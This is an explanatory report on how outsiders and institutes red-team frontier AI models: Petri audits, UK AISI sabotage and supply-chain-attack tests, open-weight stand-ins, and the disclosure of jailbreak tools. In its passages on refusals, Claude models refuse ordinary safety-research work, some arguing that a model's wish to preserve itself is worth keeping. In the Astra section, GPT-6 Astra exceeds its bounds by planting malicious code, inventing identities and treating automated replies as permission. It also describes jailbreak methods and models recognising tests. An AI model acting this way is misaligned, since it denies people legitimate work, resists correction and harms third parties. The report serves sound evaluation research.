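Anthropic's second auditor gives some idea of how much the helpful-only model mattered, because it ran on the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4. It was told to look for worrying behaviour but given no list of scenarios. It investigated each of the six models 50 times, for about half an hour each time, and mainly found ways to get harmful information. The OpenAI models again seemed somewhat easier to misuse, although o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. A public auditor model could therefore produce a similar overall picture, at least with the filters relaxed. Anthropic later claimed that Petri users with customer accounts can roughly recreate the exercise. This is plausible, but they would probably miss some of the most serious misuse findings.

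Special access also did not make the comparison fair. Anthropic had built its software around Claude and passed tool calls to the OpenAI models as plain text instead of in OpenAI's own format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, often by writing that they would use one and then ending their turn. The scenarios about deception and self-preservation were so convoluted that Anthropic reported no scores for them. An independent programmer who knew OpenAI's API well could have fixed the tool-call format without anyone's permission. Bowman and colleagues expect published evaluation materials to spread further than closely coordinated exchanges, which take a lot of organising.

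Companies can also withdraw this kind of permission for reasons unrelated to safety research. Engadget reported that by the time the results came out in August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models.

### How UK AISI tested for sabotage

UK AISI used Petri to test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly do a bad job of safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI describes the work on the Claude models as part of its collaboration with Anthropic.

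The researchers varied four things across scenarios: the purpose of the research (such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or better at maths), the task, whether the research would change the model under test or a different one, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. By changing one at a time, they could see what affected the model's behaviour.

The researchers found that the public version of Petri often invented implausible tools, so they wrote an add-on that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. They designed it by inspecting the requests that their own copy of Claude Code sent to Anthropic. To test it, they had it simulate tasks that AISI staff had done with the real Claude Code. Shown a real transcript next to a simulated one, the most accurate model identified the simulation 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. Any organisation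 that used Claude Code and had good programmers could in principle have done the same work.

AISI found no sabotage. An AI judge flagged some of the transcripts, but people who read a sample of them concluded that every flag was a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and whether they refused depended most on the purpose of the research. Some refusals included the argument that a model's wish to preserve itself could be valid and worth keeping.

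An outsider could have found Sonnet 4.5's refusals, and those of Opus 4.5 after its release. Testing Opus 4.5 early gave Anthropic a chance to respond before customers had the model. AISI could also read the Claude models' full chains of thought, but not GPT-5's, so its results for GPT-5 are closer to what an outsider would get. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases with reasoning on. Souly and colleagues caution that they could not see GPT-5's reasoning and that the model writes little while using tools, so it may have considered the possibility without showing it.

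The finding of no sabotage would be stronger evidence if the same method had caught a model known to sabotage. In January 2026, Anthropic ran such a check on its own pre-release audit, using three models it had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and cleared two harmless models. But Anthropic had not trained the three to hide what they were doing, so the result is only evidence about models without that training. Outsiders can't train a version of Claude to run this check, but they can train an open-weight model, as AuditBench did with its planted behaviours, and use it to test a tool before trusting the tool when it finds no problem in a closed model.

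### The Astra test

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra depended more on special access. Several AI models had already attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, so *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examined how often Astra would do something similar. The researchers put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. An AI auditor, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated all the computers and people involved.

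Astra tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project outside the challenge in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Astra sometimes invented identities to win a developer's trust. On the ten scenarios that had produced this behaviour most often, AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of bounds. The most serious attacks then fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

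OpenAI had provided a version of Astra with the cyber classifiers off and its full chain of thought visible. On a public account, the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. An outsider using one could have correctly reported that the product was fairly safe in these scenarios, but would have learned little about what the model would do if the classifiers failed or OpenAI ran it without them.

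The chain of thought also helped explain the attacks. In the same ten scenarios, Astra requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs and always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. It also often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that they were not. Souly and colleagues regard this awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of their results, and its seriousness would have been hard to estimate without the reasoning. An outsider would see the request and the attack, but usually not the reasoning between them.

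AISI also ran an internal version of Petri that was better than the public one. AISI had given the auditor tools for calculations it tended to get wrong and a larger budget for going back to correct mistakes. Publishing these improvements would help outsiders run more believable tests, though they would still face the classifiers.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

A researcher who can't access a closed model's internals can study those of an open-weight model instead, without risking an account ban. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that red teams can attack such a model with the same freedom as a real adversary. But the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so a university that no longer needs permission may still lack the money. Researchers also can't reproduce a model's training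 from its weights alone, because they would need the data and code.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

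These figures compare released models. If a laboratory uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, an open-weight stand-in that is four months behind the public frontier is six months behind the model the laboratory's own red team is testing.

A lag of a few months can matter for some risks. The rate of serious attacks in AISI's scenarios rose from 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, to 29% for Astra, whose results AISI published about three months later. Part of the increase may be because Astra was more likely to treat its surroundings as simulated. Even so, someone studying a model from June would have had much less of this behaviour to examine. The behaviour may also depend on how OpenAI trained Astra, in which case an equally capable open-weight model might behave quite differently. The lag matters less for questions that researchers can study on older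 models, such as how to catch a judge model's mistakes.

Open-weight models and closed products also differ in their protections. An open-weight model's safety training is part of its weights, which anyone can retrain. A closed product may add classifiers, monitoring and account bans. A researcher can use an open model to study how well refusal training survives an attack, but not to learn whether OpenAI's classifiers would have stopped the attack.

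### When findings carry over

Some findings carry over from open-weight models to closed ones. For example, fake chains of thought worked on many kinds of model. But the 95 attacks published after Gray Swan's contest worked on an open-weight model and no closed one. An attack that succeeds on an open-weight model is worth testing on a closed one, but its success doesn't reliably predict the result.

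In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council studied whether fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe. They did the work on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on collections of ordinary questions and answers, then gave the models 440 harmful requests and counted how many each one fulfilled. Fine-tuning made both models substantially more compliant, whichever collection the researchers used.

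The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own interface, and it seemed to become safer. OpenAI's log recorded a check against its usage policies before the new model became available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI also added moderation during the training or when the model answered. They therefore could not tell whether GPT-4o-mini was undamaged or a filter was hiding the damage. The fine-tuned model did write abusive replies, including a death threat, of a kind they had not seen from the original, which is some evidence of damage.

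Earlier research they cite found that the same two collections made both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more harmful, so the open model's result would have correctly predicted the closed model's. By 2025 this was apparently no longer true, and only OpenAI knows what changed. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI may well have been protecting its users sensibly, but the protection made the experiment almost impossible to interpret.

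Partway through the study, OpenAI also warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten test questions asked for political persuasion. The researchers could not resolve the problem before their deadline, so they dropped those questions and continued with the remaining 430. As a result, they could not run the same test on the closed model as on the open ones, even though they were working for a government safety institute.

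Open-weight models are most useful for working out why a failure happens and what signs it leaves. A researcher who finds that a particular kind of fine-tuning weakens refusals can predict how a closed model will behave and test the prediction through a customer account. If the prediction fails, the researcher may not learn whether the theory was wrong or the developer had added a filter.

### Which results others can reproduce

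Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, explain why results on closed models are hard to reproduce. They identify three problems:

- **Versioning.** A company can change a model without changing its name, or retire it. In one comparison they cite, accuracy at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the GPT models.
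- **Credit assignment.** The reply may come from a system that includes hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software, so a researcher can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the model itself.
- **Information restriction.** Some questions need information that the company withholds. To measure how confident a model is, for example, a researcher usually needs its token probabilities. Asking the model for a percentage is no substitute, because it can't read its own probabilities.

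How much these problems matter depends on the claim. The table applies their conclusions to the invoice assistant from the beginning.

| Claim | Can a closed model support it? | Can an open-weight model support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has hidden an error at least once | Yes | Yes |
| It hides errors in 2% of these scenarios | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| It hides errors more often than a rival does | Only if both versions stay fixed and the tester can separate each model from the software around it | Yes |
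| It hides errors because of a particular mechanism inside the model | No | Sometimes, though the tester may need the training data |

Closed models limit red teaming less than they limit most research, because a red-teaming result is often a single example showing that a behavior can occur. A genuine transcript of an assistant hiding an error is still evidence that it did so, even after the model is updated. Claims about rates and rankings, such as those from Petri, hold up less well. Researchers can record the exact version and date, so readers at least know when not to expect the same result. Others could repeat the test if the company guaranteed lasting access to fixed versions, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that both offered this and gave assurances that the versions stayed the same.

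A fixed open-weight model solves the versioning problem, provided researchers keep a copy and record the hardware and software they used. Scores can still vary. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama five times with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% at one stage of training. A laboratory that tested a new fix once, against a single baseline, could mistake a difference caused by the seed for an improvement.

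Repeating an experiment is also cheaper on a small open model. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini cost the researchers about $38 on one collection and $17 on the other, so they repeated the training only on the $17 collection.

### Problems that remain with better code

Auditor models sometimes refuse to write tests. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped build Dreadnode's red-teaming agent, says in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the model running the agent may mistake legitimate work for an attempt to cause harm. His team therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to write and judge its attacks on Llama Scout. AISI had similar trouble with much milder work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to reformat some descriptions of AISI's test scenarios because the research involved deception. On another project, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help only after a researcher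 wrote a page of questions and answers justifying the work, and the early version of Opus 4.5 refused even then.

A laboratory can avoid refusals by using a helpful-only auditor, as Anthropic did in 2025. An outsider can switch to an open-weight model that refuses less, but it may be a weaker auditor. Without releasing a helpful-only model, developers could let registered researchers use an auditor that writes test scenarios but refuses other harmful requests. They would need to monitor its use, because a test scenario may contain a working attack.

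Judges will also keep making mistakes, and faster tools make the mistakes harder to catch. Dreadnode's agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. Help Net Security warns that a team with a dashboard of 232 "critical" findings still has to work out which are real and which are scoring errors. Someone who knows the subject has to read the transcripts, as AISI's staff did before dismissing the apparent sabotage. A judge can also fail when the target changes. Astra's reasoning was so unlike that of earlier models that AISI's tools missed some passages in which the model called the environment simulated. The team then had to check each message separately, and could do so only because it had the full reasoning.

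Evaluation awareness can come from flaws in the simulation, such as an impossible file or an odd tool, or from the unusual situation being simulated. Better code mainly helps with the first. Souly and colleagues largely removed such flaws in ordinary coding tasks, but the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. For example, it is unusual for an assistant to choose the training data for its own replacement, however realistic the file system is. If laboratories start giving models such tasks every day, the scenarios will become less suspicious, but only the laboratories will know what the real tasks look like.

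Even AISI had to guess, setting its scenarios in an imagined version of Claude Code inside Anthropic and writing the instructions itself. Outsiders have less to go on, because most companies publish neither their products' system prompts nor the prompts they use internally. Anthropic publishes part of Claude's system prompt, and the earlier experiments on realistic coding tests suggest that more such material would help. Companies could publish old internal prompts and a few ordinary task records with the confidential details removed. This would take far less effort than admitting another team of evaluators, and anyone with a copy of Petri could use the material.

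## Whether publishing attack tools helps defenders more than attackers

Neither side of this dispute denies that anyone who can download a red-teaming tool can use it to attack. They disagree about whether publishing a tool helps attackers more than it helps defenders fix flaws. The extra harm may range from almost none to a great deal, depending on whether criminals already have a similar tool or could build one, and on how quickly developers can repair the flaws, if they can at all. The dispute is mostly about tools for jailbreaks and prompt injection, since Petri's scenarios about deception and sabotage offer criminals little.

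Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out a way to think about such decisions. They wrote after an argument over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. For attack tools, their framework leads to four main questions:

- How easily could attackers build the tool themselves? Publication helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", among people skilled enough to use the tool but not to invent it.
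- How quickly can a developer repair a deployed model once it knows about a failure?
- Does the failure carry over to other models, whose developers would then need their own repairs?
- Can anyone repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded?

Researchers often add that someone else would soon publish the same work anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could use it at once. They suggest that researchers ask what rule the whole field should follow.

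A made-up case shows how the answers interact. A researcher finds a jailbreak on day 0, and attackers would find it on their own on day 120. The developer needs 30 days to retrain its model after learning of the problem. Without a warning, the developer would notice the attacks 50 days after they began. The table shows the number of days in the first year on which attackers have a working attack.

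| What the researcher does | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights that nobody repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 80 days | 245 days |
| Publishes at once | 30 days | 365 days |
| Warns the developer, then publishes on day 90 | 0 days | 275 days |

Warning the developer first is clearly best for the hosted model, and even immediate publication is better than telling no one. For the downloaded weights, publication only adds to the exposure, though waiting 90 days reduces the added exposure from 120 days to 30. The table understates the harm of publication because publishing may let thousands of people use an attack that only a few knew before.

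### What publication did in ordinary software

Computer security mostly follows the third row of the table. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that people who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before the details become public. Working attack code is also widely available in public collections such as Exploit-DB.

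Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* used data on 13 million computers and other assets at nearly 500 organisations to test what happens when someone publishes attack code before a patch exists. Attacks began 98 days earlier on average, organisations did not patch any faster, and signatures for detecting the attacks took longer to appear. According to SC Magazine, organisations had patched a median of 46.3% of systems after three months when the attack code came first, almost the same as when it didn't. An earlier volume in the series put the attackers' head start at 47 days, as Duo reported, and found that attackers had the advantage in nine of the 15 months studied and defenders in six.

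These results are a strong argument against publishing before a patch, but they offer little evidence about publishing afterwards. Cyentia also found nearly 15 times as much attack activity against flaws with public attack code as against flaws without it. Much of that difference could arise because people write code for flaws in widely used software, which criminals would attack anyway. Another possible explanation, given in the 2020 announcement of the earlier research carried by TMCnet (2020), is that public code may help defenders recognise attacks they would otherwise have missed.

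Poor records can also exaggerate the harm of publication. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that a data-collection program had recorded 2,225 pieces of published attack code as actual attacks, which made up 40% of the evidence of exploitation. Correcting the error reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Researchers using data with this error would find that publication leads to attacks almost by definition, because published code would itself be counted as an attack.

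Defenders could get more out of published attack code than they do. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that turns this code into rules for detecting the attack in a computer's logs. For 33 of the 45 flaws it examined, Python attack code was public before any detection rule, by a median of 22 days. Defenders with such a system could have started looking for those attacks about three weeks earlier. This is compatible with Cyentia's results, because Cyentia measured what organisations actually did.

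### Where the comparison with software fails

A software patch usually stops an attack by correcting a particular mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. But a model's failure may have no single mistake behind it. Fake chains of thought worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and they still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol after it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, at a rate OpenAI gives only as below 10%. If the true rate were 5% and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Training against this kind of attack is valuable, but publishing the attack remains risky afterward.

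Developers cannot fix some weaknesses. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people trust a familiar voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Tools for attacking chatbots and agents are probably a less difficult case, since a developer can at least retrain a model that runs on its own servers.

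Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor or limit the use of that copy, update its safeguards or withdraw it (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). The developer can release a safer version, but it protects only the people who choose to install it.

Attack tools matter less to a criminal who has the model's weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200, after which the model no longer needed to be jailbroken. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that researchers did something similar to a closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. But a company that hosts the model can detect this and close the account.

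Publishing an attack on an open-weight model most exposes the businesses that have built products on it. An attacker can send messages to a shop's customer assistant but can't retrain it, so a new jailbreak or prompt injection gives the attacker a real advantage. These businesses need a warning, but the model's developer may not know who they are.

### The Dreadnode disclosure dispute

Dreadnode's 2026 test of its red-teaming agent on Llama Scout raised most of these problems. The company published some of the model's harmful replies word for word, including malicious code and chemical instructions. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he "had not coordinated disclosure with Meta prior to publication" and that the work was mainly meant to raise awareness and demonstrate research. He also had not checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resisted the same attacks.

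Dheekonda's main defence is that the techniques were already public, so defenders gain from testing their systems before attackers do. This argument is fairly good for the techniques, especially since Meta could not have repaired every downloaded copy, but weaker for the agent. Dheekonda accepts that people can now combine and run attacks with less effort and programming skill, which brings less capable attackers into the Goldilocks zone.

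His defence does not cover the harmful replies. Accurate instructions for making a dangerous chemical are just as dangerous when they come from a well-known jailbreak. Dreadnode did have one good reason to show its evidence, because readers who see only an AI judge's score can't tell whether the attack succeeded. But it could have shown the full text to a few reviewers and published an edited version. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) did this, giving the complete transcripts only to peer reviewers and the affected companies, and publishing cleaned-up prompts and the scoring rules.

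Disclosure rules for AI would have to be more specific than software rules about whom to warn. For an open-weight model, researchers would need to warn the developer, the main companies hosting the model and any businesses known to depend on it. The rules would also need to cover dangerous replies separately and set a deadline that works when no fix is expected. For example, Llama Scout was released in April 2025, and an embargo that lasted until every copy was safe would never end.

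The rules would also have to define what is new enough to report. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its author did not notify the companies because the general techniques were familiar. The companies may still not have known that the techniques worked on these models, and a short message to them would have taken little effort.

Such omissions are common in related research. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that hack into computer systems. Half released their code or included the attacking prompts, and 7% explicitly withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned reporting this to the model's provider, though some researchers may have done so. Of the 54 papers, 57% acknowledged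 that their work could be misused, but only 15% described a concrete measure against misuse.

### Options between full release and secrecy

Researchers and companies have already tried several compromises. They differ in whom they leave out and in who gets to make that decision.

| Option | Who gains | Who loses out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the harness but not the attack collection | Researchers who want to run their own tests | Anyone who wants to check the original results exactly | The tool's makers |
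| Host a trained attacker for approved users | Vetted evaluators, and smaller developers if the host admits them | Unaffiliated researchers | The laboratory that hosts it |
| Delay the release | Developers who can repair their models in time, then everyone | Outside testers during the delay, and users of models that nobody repairs | Usually the person who found the attack |
| Give different groups different levels of access | Defenders of important systems | People without credentials or in excluded countries | Usually the developer, though a public body could |

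*REPRO* (2026) takes the first approach with an automated red-teaming framework. It withholds the full set of attacks but will give companies the ones that worked on their models if they ask. This offers limited protection, because anyone with a good enough harness can produce a new set. With an agent as fast as Dreadnode's, that might take an attacker only an afternoon and some model fees. Withholding the set makes more sense when skilled people spent weeks finding the attacks.

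Hosting would suit GPT-Red, which OpenAI currently uses only internally. OpenAI already gives vetted security researchers similar access to a model for testing ordinary software, GPT-5.5-Cyber. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this model can plan an attack on a system and check the plan with a simulated attack. The host keeps the weights, records how people use the model and can cut off anyone who misuses it. But an approved user could still copy the attacks the model writes, and the host would learn what evaluators were testing, which is awkward if the target belongs to a competitor. The host could reduce the first problem by sending successful attacks directly to the target's developer and giving the evaluator only the results. To solve the second, an outside body would have to run the service.

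Delaying publication is the easiest option to adopt. *PrompTrend*, a 2025 project that collects attacks from online communities, told companies about attacks above a set severity score within 48 hours and waited 90 days before publishing them. A delay helps only until attackers can reproduce the work. Two master's students at Brown University made their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. GPT-Red would be far harder to copy because few organisations can afford the training, so delaying its release would protect people for longer. If its attacks also work on other companies' models, though, the delay has to be long enough for the slowest company to respond.

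### What one tiered release achieved

The best evidence on tiered access comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model finds flaws in ordinary software, so the results apply only indirectly to tools that attack AI models. Mosk compared 13 large US organisations that had the model with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The US group more than doubled the number of flaws it disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

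Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the US group's disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and the share fell because the US group disclosed more flaws, so the lower share doesn't mean anyone is safer yet. The result does show that the extra disclosures did not bring extra attacks, which was one of the main fears, but it can't show what would have happened if attackers had also had Mythos. Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches. Anthropic also chose the participants, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

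Independent researchers did not get access to the model either. Those who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They stayed in the market but moved to code that Mythos had not searched. Firms in China and Russia could not switch to other software and had to protect their own with weaker models.

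Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes or an international standards body set the tiers instead of developers. That would reduce the conflict of interest, though an institute might still exclude foreigners. Gomes objects more broadly that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards tools and providers that nobody monitors. A researcher whom OpenAI turned away from a hosted attacker could use PyRIT or another public tool. The restriction would still keep the strongest attacks from most criminals, but the host would no longer see what the rejected applicants were doing.

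### The missing measurements

None of these studies measures attacks on AI models before and after someone publishes a tool. Developers could do this with their own logs. For several tools with known release dates, they would search for attacks with the same distinctive features before and after each date, and record how many succeeded and when a fix took effect. They would compare these with attacks that researchers had reported privately. They would need to use the same search for both periods, or better detection after publication would look like an increase in attacks.

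They would also have to start before the tool's release. Fable has a 30-day limit on stored customer data, for example, so if Anthropic waited three months after a tool came out, it might no longer have the records it needed for comparison. Open-weight models have no central log. Companies that host them could count attacks on their own servers and report how many customers still use an old version after a safer one comes out, but nobody can count what happens on private computers.
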